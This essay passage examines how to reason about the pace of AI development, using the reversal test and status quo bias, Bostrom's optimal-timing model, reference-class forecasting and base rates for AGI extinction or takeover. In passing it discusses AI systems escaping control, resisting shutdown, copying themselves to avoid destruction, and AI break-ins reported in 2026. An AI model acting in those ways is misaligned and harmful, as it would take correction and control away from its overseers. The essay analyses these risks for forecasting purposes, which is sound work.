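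**Any change is risky.** If a change might bring a large loss and at most a small gain, it may be prudent to leave things alone. Bostrom and Ord answer that surprises can also be good. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as clever as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or most of what we now enjoy. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, objects that although a cleverer tribe would probably have lived longer, there is no good reason to think it would have been happier.

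The danger of going faster is a weak reason to keep AI progress at its current speed. If faster progress makes it more likely that people will lose control of AI, slower progress should make it less likely. An official who says for this reason that speeding up by 10% would be reckless has to explain why slowing down by 10% would not be prudent.

A record of safe use can be a strong defence of today's level of AI capability. Suppose a bridge has carried trucks of up to 20 tons for years. Allowing 21 tons would bring in an extra $1,000 a year, but with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a collapse costing $50 million, the average loss would be $5,000 a year. Lowering the limit to 19 tons would give up $1,000 and make the bridge no safer, if it really is safe at 20. So 20 tons is a local optimum because it is the heaviest load that anyone has seen the bridge bear.

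Someone could defend stopping at today's AI systems in the same way, on the grounds that they are the strongest people have tried without disaster. This argument works only if any serious harm from those systems would have shown up by now, and if the next step offers little compared with what it risks. It would also have justified stopping at the systems of 2022. A defender who is glad that nobody stopped then should say what is different about the next step. They may be able to answer that continuing in 2022 was a bad gamble, even though it paid off.

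On a person-affecting view of ethics, we should benefit people who are alive now or will live whatever we do, but we have no duty to bring better-off people into existence instead. Bostrom and Ord reply that almost everyone still agrees it would be foolish to lower your own intelligence by eating lead paint. Anyone who agrees should explain why becoming slightly cleverer would not be good for you.

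This view matters for AI because the pace of AI development affects people who are alive now. A faster pace might save someone who is dying, but it might also put a healthy child at risk. There is no obvious reason why the total benefit to these people should peak at the pace companies happen to have reached.

### Estimating the best time

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to estimate when building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be best for people alive today. The reversal test, which the paper does not cite, cannot provide such an estimate. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, so waiting is not safe either.

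In his simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, and they would live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching superintelligence immediately would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years. If success added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

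Bostrom then allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer. Let *p* be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. Let *m₀* be today's yearly death rate, 1/40, and *m₁* the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The best wait, in years, is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p* × (*m₀* + *r*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*) ]

where ln is the natural logarithm, and a negative result means launching at once. The formula finds the point at which another year of safety work would no longer save enough lives to make up for the people who would die during that year.

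Suppose safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, which makes *r* about 0.105. If the risk today is 10%, it is best not to wait. At 20% the best wait is eight months, and at 50% it is more than nine years. The best wait depends just as much on the assumed benefit. If success added only 20 years of life, the best wait at a 10% risk would be about four years instead of none.

These differences support the reasoning behind the reversal test. Changing an uncertain number moves the best launch date by years, so companies would be on course for it only by luck. In Bostrom's fuller models, the best launch date is often earlier than the default. He also expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he favours a faster pace until then and a brief pause before full release, which is not a defence of the status quo.

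In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The model's main weakness is that it counts only people alive today, so it gives no weight to the future generations who would never live if AI killed everyone. In a reply to readers of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, the version on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom said he would not endorse this stance all things considered.

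### The double reversal test

Nobody can add up all the costs and risks of a change precisely, so people fall back on intuition, which can bring back status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord designed the double reversal test to get a single judgment that already takes all these costs and risks into account.

In their story, a poison that will cause mild brain damage enters the water supply, and nobody can remove it. Doctors have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to make up for the damage, and it seems obvious that people should take it. Years later the poison starts to disappear. If nobody does anything, people will become more intelligent than they were before the poison came. Should they add poison to the water to prevent this?

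Almost everyone would say no, which means accepting a world in which the therapy has made people cleverer than before. Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong case for using the therapy even if no poison ever appears, unless some other consideration outweighs it.

Suppose AI progress runs at a speed of 100. An earthquake shuts several of the factories that make AI chips, and a government subsidy pays for new ones. Later, the damaged factories reopen.

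| Stage | Intelligence | Speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 100 | 100 |
| **After the shock** | Poison lowers it to 95 | The chip shortage lowers it to 80 |
| **After the remedy** | Gene therapy restores it to 100 | New factories restore it to 100 |
| **When the shock ends** | It rises to 105 | It rises to 120 |

Someone who opposes speeding up AI should answer two questions. Would it be good to build the new factories? And when the old ones reopen, would it be good to close the new ones to keep the speed at 100?

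If they would build the factories and then keep them open, they accept a speed of 120 as long as nobody has to propose it. That suggests status quo bias in their opposition to speeding up now. If they would build the factories and later close them, they care about a speed of 100 in particular and should say why. If they would welcome the shortage as a delay and not build the factories, they want AI to go slower than it does now. Many people who fear losing control of AI would give that answer, and it shows no sign of bias.

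This version is flawed because someone might keep a working factory open only to avoid wasting money, without thinking that faster AI is good. The water story has a similar flaw: people may refuse to poison a reservoir because poisoning people is wrong, whatever the consequences. Bostrom and Ord say the answer already reflects the losses caused by the change. It does reflect the losses from adapting to the new level, but it also reflects the losses from going back, which have no bearing on whether the new level is better.

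We can repair the AI version by supposing that carmakers will buy the extra chips at the same price. The government could then hold AI at its old speed without closing anything or losing money. Anyone who still wants the chips to go to AI companies does prefer the faster speed.

Christian Weidemann criticised the double test in a 2009 essay. According to the encyclopedia article *Reversal test*, he thinks it can confuse the issue, and that the practical question may be how the costs of the transition compare with the benefits. He has a point, since the test can show that an intuition is unreliable, but it cannot supply the figures that a government needs when deciding whether to subsidise chip factories. Few people have tried to use the test, and as of 2016, Clarke had found no philosopher who had applied it in a published article or book.

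The earthquake scenario is useful for one dispute about AI, which is whether to pause its development. Bostrom lists ways a pause could backfire: companies might move their work to less careful countries, governments might build an oppressive system to enforce the pause, and military projects might continue in secret. These are objections to the means of slowing AI, and none of them would apply if an earthquake caused the delay. Whether opponents of a pause would rush to build new factories or let the shortage run its course therefore shows whether they object to the delay itself or to how governments would impose it.

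### Today's systems or today's speed

The status quo in AI can mean today's systems or today's rate of progress, and we can't preserve both, just as a passenger in a moving car can't keep both their speed and their position. Halting development would preserve the systems but end the current rate of progress, while letting it continue would preserve the rate and soon replace the systems. People who want to stop and people who want to carry on can therefore each accuse the other of disrupting the status quo.

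Bostrom and Ord distinguish two meanings of "status quo": the present value of some quantity, and whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, adds that the status quo also depends on which feature of a thing people have in mind. In 1985 Coca-Cola replaced its drink with a sweeter one that had done better in blind taste tests. Customers were angry about losing the old formula, not about the taste of the new one. So we need to know which status quo someone has in mind before asking whether they are biased towards it.

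People who want to pause AI want to stay at the level of today's systems, so they should say whether they would also like to go back to weaker ones. Someone who would not go back could answer, as with the bridge, that today's systems, unlike stronger ones, have proved safe in use.

The reversal test also applies to people who oppose any slowing of AI progress, for whom the status quo is today's speed. Would they support a policy that made progress 10% faster? If so, they pass the test. If they think faster would also be worse, they need to explain why the present speed is best. The common argument that slowing down would let a rival country catch up supports going faster rather than staying at today's speed, because by the same logic speeding up would extend the lead.

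The double test also works in this direction. Suppose a discovery raises the speed of progress from 100 to 120, and governments respond by requiring long safety trials that bring it back to 100. Later the benefits of the discovery run out, and the speed will fall to 80 unless governments drop the trials. Someone who would have introduced the trials and would now keep them has accepted slower progress in return for safety, and should explain why the same trials would be a bad idea today. Someone who would never have introduced them wants AI to go faster and shows no sign of status quo bias.

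### Valuing what already exists

Nebel argues that preferring the status quo is not always a mistake. He draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who held that people have a reason to preserve existing valuable things, even when they could replace them with something equally good or better. In the Bible, Job loses his ten children and later has ten more, but few people would say that the later children make up for the loss of the first. Nebel argues that a replacement can also fail to make up for the loss of a work of art, a culture or an institution.

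If he is right, some people can answer the reversal test. Those who oppose raising intelligence might say that a change in either direction would damage ways of life worth keeping. Nebel considers this only a partial defense, because the benefits of a change may still outweigh the loss. He also regards the test as useful but fallible evidence of irrational bias.

His argument does not apply to everything that exists. He imagines a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right without expense or disruption, changing every sign and adjusting every driver's memory. Many people would see no reason to stay on the left just because Britain already drives there. The current speed of AI progress is more like the side of the road than Job's children, since hardly anyone values it for its own sake.

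AI might destroy some things people value, such as a craft that takes decades to learn or voters' ability to trust what they see on film. Wanting to protect these is a good reason to oppose faster progress. But today's speed may already be eroding them, so the same reason probably favours slower progress. To use Nebel's defence for today's speed in particular, someone would have to name something valuable that both faster and slower progress would harm.

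### Where the test gives little help

Clarke argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord think, and that they overlooked one way of meeting its burden of proof. He is right about the first point in the case of AI, partly because Bostrom and Ord's original example assumed that the treatment was medically safe. Clarke distinguishes the side effects of a successful enhancement from the harms of an attempt that backfires, and assuming safety excludes much of the harm from failed attempts.

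The same distinction separates the two worries about AI. Software that makes convincing fake videos of a candidate is working as its user intended, so we can assume that it functions properly and still ask how it affects elections. Losing control of AI is a case of backfiring, so anyone who assumes that AI will do what people want has already assumed that this worry is wrong.

Irreversible changes cause a different problem for the simple test, which treats a step up and a step down as opposites of the same kind. Once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), others can copy them and the company cannot take them back. If it delays publication for a year, it can still publish afterwards. Someone who has no idea whether publication would do good or harm can therefore reasonably prefer the delay, especially if they expect to learn more during that year.

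Some questions have only a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a machine may decide to kill without a person's approval, so there is no slight change in the opposite direction to consider. It sometimes helps to ask about a related quantity, such as the share of a weapon's decisions that a person must approve, but the answer may not settle the original question.

Testing only one quantity can also hide others that matter more. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticises debates about enhancement, and according to *Reversal test* he objects that people are not sets of parameters to optimise separately or without regard to their history. Someone might reject both faster and slower AI progress because she cares about how far safety research lags behind capability, and a slowdown that delayed both equally would not help. The test should then be applied to that gap. She would presumably want it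 smaller, not larger, so she would pass.

Nordmann complains more broadly that philosophers imagine an incredible future and then debate it as if it were on its way. *Against nanoethics* summarises his view that "ethical concern is a scarce resource", which people should direct at what is already happening. This objection is somewhat persuasive against thought experiments about superintelligence, but much less so against asking whether AI progress should be 10% faster or slower, because that progress is already happening.

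He also says that Bostrom and Ord shift the burden of proof as creationists do when they point out that biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution. Clarke answers that creationists are trying to escape overwhelming evidence, and that no comparable evidence supports the opponents of enhancement. In a dispute about AI, Clarke's reply is fair only if the burden falls on everyone who defends the present speed of development, whether against a slowdown or an acceleration.

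### Evidence that the tests work

Researchers have tested a similar method. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give you a lifetime of wonderful experiences, none of them real. Many people say they would refuse to plug in. Anyone who refuses because they value reality should also want to unplug if they learn that they have been in the machine all along. Felipe De Brigard and Dan Weijers each put versions of this scenario to people, and their results broadly supported the idea that people tend to prefer whichever life they already have.

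These experiments help show that the bias exists, but not that taking the reversal test improves anyone's judgment. Nobody seems to have tested that directly, for AI or anything else. Bostrom and Ord infer that if people change their minds after the test, status quo bias must have affected their earlier view. But people may also change their minds because they feel pressured and want to sound consistent.

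An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would recruit several hundred people and have half of them consider whether AI progress should be 10% slower. The other half would answer an unrelated question about AI, so that both groups spent the same time thinking about the subject. Researchers would then ask everyone whether progress should be 10% faster, and ask again a month later, in private and without a reminder of the test. If the difference between the groups had disappeared by then, the test had probably changed what people said more than what they thought.

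## Choosing which past technologies to compare AI with

Someone who has corrected for their own biases still has to estimate how likely a harm is. They can start with similar cases from the past. In reference-class forecasting, they choose a set of past cases to compare with the new one (the reference class), count how often the outcome occurred in that set, and then adjust for whatever makes the new case different.

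### Why forecasters count first

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman formed a team to write a textbook on decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, as Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he asked everyone to write down how much longer a finished draft would take. The guesses ran from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had done from the same stage. Fox said about 40% had never finished, and he couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years. Fox had known this but had not connected it with his own guess. The book took eight years, and nobody used it.

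Kahneman admits that such a close match was luck. He argues more generally that many things can disrupt a large project, such as divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies. Each is too unlikely to plan for, but the records of past projects already include the delays that such events caused.

*The outside view*, by Collins, quotes a fuller procedure that Dan Lovallo and Kahneman published in 2003. The forecaster chooses a class, sets out its range of outcomes, and guesses where in that range the new case will fall. They then ask how accurate such guesses have been and move theirs towards the class average, going further the less accurate those guesses were. Nobody has a record of correctly predicting what machines more capable than people will do, so a guess about them should end up close to the class average. Choosing the right class is therefore especially important.

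Sometimes a less obvious class of past cases gives a better forecast. Lovallo and Kahneman imagine a company that wants to make olefins, a raw material for plastics, by a new process. Its managers may compare the planned plant with existing olefin plants, but they might forecast better by looking at plants that made other chemicals by new processes, because the newness of the process may affect the result more than the product does. The class should be large enough to give a meaningful count, and its members should be similar enough to the new case to make the comparison valid.

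Collins also describes an experiment that shows why it helps to count before hearing the details. People chose between two treatments for an imaginary disease, one that worked for 90% of patients and one that worked for 50%. When the better treatment came with a story about a patient it had helped, 90% of people chose it, but only 39% did when the story was about a patient it had failed. A vivid story about AI curing a child or running out of control could distort a forecast in the same way.

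Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who ran large forecasting tournaments, found that the most accurate forecasters tend to start from a base rate. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) illustrates this with the chance of war between the two Koreas. They last fought about 50 years ago, which suggests a chance of no more than about 20% per decade. North Korea has fewer allies than it used to, so a forecaster might lower that to 15%.

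People often object that AI is unlike anything before it. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, warned that decision makers tend to treat every problem as unique and so neglect the statistics of the past. Tetlock and Gardner, in *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters*, reply that uniqueness is a matter of degree. *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that the American Planning Association recommends reference class forecasting especially for non-routine projects. But planners of a non-routine railway can still look up what hundreds of other railways cost, while there is no earlier case of people building a machine more capable than themselves. The method has succeeded mostly in fields where forecasters can easily agree on a reference class and find plenty of finished cases, and neither condition holds for AI.

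### Alarm about earlier technologies

People who say worry about AI is just another scare are using technology panics as their reference class. A technology panic is a wave of public alarm about a new technology, out of proportion to the evidence at the time.

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported on several hundred children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Americans had owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and owned 44 million by 1940. Many parents today would be delighted if their children put down their phones and listened to a radio play, as the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) remarks in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*. She thinks such alarms recur in four stages:

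1. **Panic creation.** A new technology spreads, and people blame it for some change that already troubles them, such as teenage violence.
2. **Political outsourcing.** Politicians gain attention by taking up the worry, and ask scientists to find the answer.
3. **Wheel reinvention.** Scientists start almost from scratch, because they have no shared theory that would let them build on research into the last technology.
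4. **No progress; new panic.** Results come too slowly to guide policy. A newer technology arrives, and the worry moves on to it.

Orben makes a good case that the pattern is real, since the same questions about addiction and violence came up for radio, comic books, television, video games and social media. But she doesn't show that the answer was always "no harm". When television was the worry, a US task force named violent programmes as a major contributor to violent behaviour, although important earlier studies had found that television did not make children more aggressive. She writes that evidence didn't calm people's concerns in any of these cases, and that people simply turned to something newer. If she is right, we can infer little about the evidence from the fact that a concern faded.

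Orben defines a panic as a time of intense public worry about a technology, whether or not the worry is justified. She expects people to invent harmful technologies sooner or later, and wants research to become fast enough to detect them. She also takes seriously David Collingridge's argument that by the time a technology's harms are obvious, society depends on it too much to change it easily. She does not conclude that worries about AI will turn out to be unfounded, so citing her as proof of that goes beyond her argument. Most of her cases also concern children and entertainment, which makes them a poor guide to machines that resist shutdown.

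In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady and Castro (2023) described a cycle of panic over new technology with four stages: "Trusting Beginnings", "Rising Panic", "Deflating Fears" and "Moving On". They placed generative AI at "Rising Panic" and advised lawmakers to hold off on regulating it until the hysteria passed. Their evidence is the history of printed books, recorded sound and film. Newspapers in the 1920s blamed jazz for suicides and a murder, and a Heidelberg physician blamed the jazz age for tooth decay.

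The history gives weak support to the advice. Grady and Castro chose three technologies whose critics now look foolish, so the cycle was bound to end with people moving on. Lawmakers also can't use the cycle to judge how long to wait, because its timing varies. In their account, fear of recorded sound rose and fell within about 70 years of Edison's phonograph, whereas serious alarm about printed books began more than three centuries after Gutenberg.

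The music case suggests that rules can help a fear fade. The composer John Philip Sousa complained in 1906 that machines were copying composers' work, a concern Grady and Castro accept as legitimate. In 1942 the American musicians' union banned its members from making recordings, and it agreed to lift the ban in return for royalties. Musicians' worry about money faded partly because of these payments.

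Using technology panics as the reference class is also circular. If a panic is alarm out of proportion to the evidence, placing AI in the class assumes that the alarm about AI is disproportionate, which is the question in dispute. To avoid this, the class would have to include every new technology that alarmed people, whether or not they were right. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* concludes more cautiously from the history of privacy panics, which began with portable cameras, that it would not be unprecedented for at least some current concerns about AI to fade in the same way. That is true, but the history doesn't show which concerns, if any, would fade.

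### Predicted ends of civilisation

In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor uses a narrower set of cases, popular predictions that industrial technology would soon destroy civilisation. These are a better comparison for the worry about losing control of AI than fears about jazz are, because people feared harm on a similar scale.

Landau-Taylor finds no popular fear of this kind before the First World War. Some Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industry would end with it, but the public took little notice. After the war, almost every commentator feared that new weapons would finish civilisation. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilisation and that air power would do most of the damage. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's people, a toll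 Landau-Taylor compares to that of the Thirty Years' War, which was fought with pikes and muskets. Then came fears of worldwide fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, nuclear winter, global warming and, most recently, AI.

Landau-Taylor thinks most of these predictions developed the same way. Intellectuals describe something that would end civilisation if it went far enough, and they are usually right about that. Some of them then argue, on weaker grounds, that it will happen within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the story without the caveats. After 20 or 30 years with no catastrophe, people lose interest. He argues that the error is always to conclude, without justification, that a possible catastrophe will happen soon.

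Any warning about AI is worth checking for this leap. Hubinger's estimate is for the next decade, so he needs evidence about that period as well as a reason to think that a superhuman machine would be dangerous. Landau-Taylor considers the evidence on timing poor. He points to a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimated when AI would transform the world. To simplify the analysis, Cotra assumed a path that she called "relatively unrealistic".

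But other people's leaps don't show whether a particular forecaster has made one. Landau-Taylor himself says that each prediction should be judged on its technical merits, and that technology's power to destroy grows over time. If so, a century of survival is less reassuring than it looks, because the dangers were smaller for most of that time. He wrote in April 2026 that current technology did not seem especially close to destroying civilisation. The break-ins by AI models that summer are the kind of evidence that should change an estimate of how soon the danger could arrive, though they were nothing like an apocalypse.

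Deciding which predictions failed is harder than his list suggests. Baldwin's contemporaries were wrong about the end of civilisation, but Landau-Taylor credits some of them with foreseeing the bombing of cities. He also says that most wealthy countries required industry to reduce its pollution in the 1970s. Marking the predictions about war and pollution as simply false would imply that there was never anything to fear, when the first was partly correct and people averted the danger described in the second.

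A reader commenting on an essay by the writer Richard Hanania pointed out that if an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be here to discuss it. Any list of past predictions of extinction will therefore contain only failures, whether the risk each time was one in a million or one in three. Predictions of lesser disasters don't have this problem, because survivors can record the ones that came true.

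### Comparing AI with things that act like it

AI can also belong to classes unrelated to public fear. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, looked for past cases that resemble superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is more capable than people in every area. He used each class to estimate how likely AGI is to cause human extinction and what share of the resources now available to people it would control. The table gives his ranges for a fifty-year period.

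| Class | What he counted | Extinction | Control of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Newly dominant species** | Species that died out, and land and living matter taken over, after a more capable species arrived | 0 to 67% | Almost 0 to 50% |
| **Known extinction risks** | Estimated odds that asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks and similar threats kill everyone | 0 to 0.06% | Not estimated |
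| **States and companies** | Their share of spending, jobs and assets | Not estimated | 5% to 50% |
| **Earlier inventions** | Inventions that could once have seemed likely to end or transform the world | 0.6% to 6% | 1% to 18% (chance of transforming the world) |
| **AI systems so far** | Deaths in reported incidents, and work that AI could automate | 0 to 0.1% | 34% to 69% |
| **Product defects** | Faulty cars, drugs and meat | Almost 0 to 59% (chance of a serious defect) | Not estimated |

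Freitas-Groff puts the chance of extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how he combines the classes. He puts the share of resources that AGI would control at between 5% and 60%. He calls the exercise rough and asks readers to adjust the numbers. His fifty-year figures cover the period after superhuman AI arrives, so readers who doubt that it will arrive soon would lower the chance of extinction by 2070.

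Even the choice of averaging method can change the answer a hundredfold. The ordinary average of his fifty-year extinction estimates is about 4%, but the geometric average, which small numbers pull down much further, is about 0.03%. For example, the ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, while their geometric average is 0.1%.

### How the class determines the answer

The highest estimates of extinction risk come from what people did to other animals. About half of all species of megafauna (large animals such as mammoths) died out after people arrived. If we are to AI as megafauna were to us, the base rate is 50%. But humans are only one of eight living species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven have never driven another species extinct. The rate averages about 6% over all eight species, and about 0.1% over some 450 species of primate.

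All three figures come from the same extinctions, so we can't use the data to choose between them. The choice depends on what made humans dangerous. If it was a level of general intelligence that chimpanzees never reached, chimpanzees are weak evidence about superhuman AI and the class should contain only humans. If it was some peculiarity of our species, the lower figures are fairer. Freitas-Groff suspects that humans may be a special case, but he notes that they are also the most intelligent species, which could mean that AI is even more dangerous. One reason to expect less danger is that people design AI and can test it, whereas mammoths had no influence over what humans were like.

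People wiped out 62% to 80% of the megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. This fits the view that a sudden jump in AI capability would be more dangerous than a gradual rise. The analogy is loose, though, because African animals had far longer to adapt to humans than anyone expects people to have to adapt to AI.

Comparing AI with known extinction risks gives the lowest figures. Freitas-Groff thinks they are probably too low for AI, because a system with its own goals might seek out survivors, which an asteroid can't do. This class also combines natural hazards that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years with recent ones, such as engineered diseases, that haven't existed long enough for us to judge their danger from their history.

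Comparing AI with earlier inventions gives a middling estimate of the risk, but not a very informative one. No earlier invention has killed everyone, so Freitas-Groff's estimate depends on how many inventions he counts and on a statistical assumption about events that have never happened. He gets 0.6% if he counts inventions individually and 5% if he groups similar ones together. He thinks this comparison probably overstates the risk, because the calculation ignores everything else we know, including how long humans have survived.

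Product defects can support almost any conclusion about AI because their rates vary so widely. The highest figure is the share of car models that manufacturers recalled within 50 years, and the lowest, about 1 in 5 billion, is an estimate of the chance that a faulty batch of meat kills someone. A forecaster first has to decide which of these an AI disaster would resemble, and after that the comparison with product defects adds little.

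In most of these classes, taking over resources is more common than causing extinction. States and companies control much of the world's wealth and have not caused human extinction. But if AI ran half the economy and people could still correct it or switch it off, they would not have lost control in the sense that worries Hubinger or Christiano. States and companies also consist of people, who can vote, resign or go on strike.

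We can use these figures to see what someone's estimate depends on. Hubinger's estimate for the next decade is above 10%, while Freitas-Groff's ordinary average for the first ten years after superhuman AI arrives is about 1%. Hubinger could defend the higher number by arguing that our effect on other animals is the best comparison, or by offering evidence about AI itself strong enough to justify a tenfold increase. A sceptic who puts the risk at one in 100,000 would have to defend relying almost entirely on comparisons with asteroids and similar hazards.

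### Reference class tennis

Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the life expectancy of a 60-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons. Smokers die earlier than average and marathon runners later, so the estimate depends on which group the insurer puts him in. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek has argued that it affects every leading theory of what probabilities are, not only the theory that defines them as frequencies.

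An insurer assessing a smoker who runs marathons can look at other smokers who run marathons, but there are fewer of them than smokers in general, so the estimate will be less reliable. Matching his diet, job and parents' health as well makes the group more similar to him but smaller, until he is its only member and the insurer has no other cases to count. When forecasters narrow the class of past technologies to match AI in the same way, they run out of cases almost immediately.

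Each side in a dispute can choose the reference class that suits it. A reader commenting on Hanania's essay gives an example. One person says that none of about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming has killed humanity, so the base rate is about 0%. Another says that about a dozen times a more intelligent species has descended from an earlier human-like one and wiped it out, so the base rate is about 100%. People on the forum LessWrong call this "reference class tennis" and, according to the commenter, advise against it.

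Both comparisons, with past inventions and with successor species, are weak. Most inventions, such as the plough, never gave anyone a reason to expect extinction, so including them adds cases that could only have turned out one way, without extinction. A species can also disappear without being wiped out, when its descendants change so much that we give them a new name. Freitas-Groff leaves such cases out of his count. People who disagree about which comparison to use can therefore settle some points by examining how the cases in each class turned out and why.

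Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose work Landau-Taylor credits with inspiring the most influential campaigners against AI, objects in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* to people who invoke the outside view as if that ended the argument. He would accept ending the argument there only where knowledge is good enough to justify it, for instance after repeated experiments that address the question directly and find large effects.

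Freitas-Groff replies that reference classes are a starting point for discussion and shouldn't settle it. He also answers the objection that such debates become "reference class tennis", with each side proposing a different class. He argues that some classes are more plausible than others even when many are available, that the spread of answers suggests a reasonable range, and that we can see which class someone has to rely on to reach an extreme estimate.

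People often misuse the outside view in the way Yudkowsky describes, though Freitas-Groff is right about how they should use it. Lewis, for example, treated his list of false alarms as a refutation of the warnings about AI. He could have used the list to form a starting estimate, but he would then have had to look at the evidence about AI.

### Three rules for choosing a class

Forecasters can't make the reference class problem go away, but they can make it harder to pick a class for the answer it gives.

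Forecasters should decide how to choose the technologies before looking at the outcomes. Someone trying to recall foolish alarms will think of novels, radio and comic books, while someone looking for harmful products will think of asbestos, leaded petrol and cigarettes, as one of Hanania's readers did. A forecaster can avoid both lists by writing down a rule for inclusion, such as every technology that reached half of American homes between 1900 and 2000. A colleague who doesn't know the list's purpose can then compile it, and no one should check which technologies did harm until it is complete.

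Anyone who compares AI with a class of past technologies should also name the feature AI shares with that class and explain how it would lead to the harm. One test is to imagine AI without that feature and ask whether the danger would change. For example, if nobody had ever been alarmed about AI, a system with the same abilities and goals would be about as likely to escape human control, or more likely if nobody took precautions. Alarm is a fact about the public, so the class of technologies that caused alarm is a poor source for estimating the probability of the harm. It is a good source for judging how much weight public alarm deserves as evidence, which requires counting how often past alarms were right.

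Finally, they should report several classes, along with what each one leaves out. A single number hides the choice that produced it.

Here is how the rules apply to the two worries.

| | AI-made misinformation swings an election | People lose control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature that matters** | It makes convincing falsehoods cheaper to produce and spread | It pursues goals of its own and can outdo the people in charge of it |
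| **Classes that share it** | Elections soon after radio, television or social media became common; campaigns that used forged letters or doctored photographs | Newly dominant species; states and companies |
| **What to count** | Elections that the falsehoods decided | Cases in which the weaker side could no longer stop or correct the stronger |
| **What the classes leave out** | Software that can write a different falsehood for every voter | The ability to design and test the stronger side, which animals never had; a stronger side that isn't made up of people |

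Past media are a good comparison for the worry about elections. Grady and Castro say that generative AI, like books, records and films, has many uses, produces new kinds of content, and makes content much cheaper. People expect more misinformation because of the drop in cost, so the resemblance is relevant to the harm. Deception is also nothing new. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* makes this point about blackmail with deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos or recordings, and it applies equally to a forged speech by a candidate.

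Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst lists 200 national elections held within ten years of a new medium reaching most voters, and historians judge that two of them were decided by falsehoods spread through that medium. The base rate is then 1% per election. If 30 similar elections take place before the end of 2028, the chance that falsehoods decide at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, assuming the elections don't affect one another. An official responsible for a single election should start from 1%, while someone asking whether it will happen in any of the 30 should start from 26%.

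Both of them should then raise the estimate if AI makes falsehoods more persuasive or helps them reach more voters. They should also lower it, because the original claim covers only AI-made content that moved more votes than older kinds of falsehood would have.

Books, records and films are a poor comparison for loss of control because, although they can mislead people, they can't copy themselves elsewhere to avoid being destroyed. A forecaster who starts from newly dominant species should say which species the class contains, since the chance of extinction is 50% if it contains humans alone, 6% if it contains all great apes and 0.1% if it contains all primates. They should then give the figure from known extinction risks, which is below 0.1%, and explain why they trust it less or more. States and companies don't provide a figure for extinction, but they show that people can create something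 that controls a large share of the world's resources and still keep some power to correct it.

None of these classes consists of cases in which people lost control of machines, so the forecaster should be ready to revise the starting figure substantially as evidence about AI itself comes in. A sceptic and a worried engineer might both follow the rules and still disagree because one would count all the great apes and the other only humans. They would then be disagreeing about whether the danger depends on intelligence at or above the human level, which matters far more to the risk from AI than whether parents in 1941 were wrong about the radio.

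## Counting how often past warnings were right

Knowing how often past alarms were right would help a forecaster decide how much weight to give a new one. Counting the correct alarms is hard because people disagree about which alarms to include and what it means for one to have been right. It helps to score every case by the same criteria.

For each warning, the scorer records who gave it, whether they helped build the technology, how they expected the harm to happen, what people did about it, and what happened afterwards. The scorer then assigns the warning one of six outcomes.

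| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Right and heeded** | The harm began, and people acted in time to limit it | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer |
| **Right and ignored** | The harm came, and nobody had acted in time | Asbestos, which a British factory inspector reported as harmful in 1898 |
| **False and acted on** | An authority acted against a harm that was unreal or far smaller than claimed | Saccharin, a sweetener that had to carry a cancer warning in the United States |
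| **False and ignored** | The harm was unreal, and no authority acted | The claim that coffee causes cancer of the pancreas |
| **Prevented** | The harm would have come, but people stopped it first | The year 2000 computer fault |
| **Unresolved** | The evidence doesn't settle the matter | Mobile phones and pregnancy |

Many warnings make more than one claim, and each claim needs its own row. Someone who says that a pesticide kills fish and that the seas will be empty in ten years may be right about the fish and wrong about the seas. Ideally, the person who describes the warning shouldn't know whether it came true. Otherwise they may remember people who were wrong as cranks and people who were right as careful scientists.

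A proposal on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, called for a dataset of past claims that a new technology would cause a catastrophe. It suggested paying researchers up to $20,000 to compile it within about two months. They would record whether the people who gave each warning were also building the technology, and whether the claim could have withstood informed criticism at the time.

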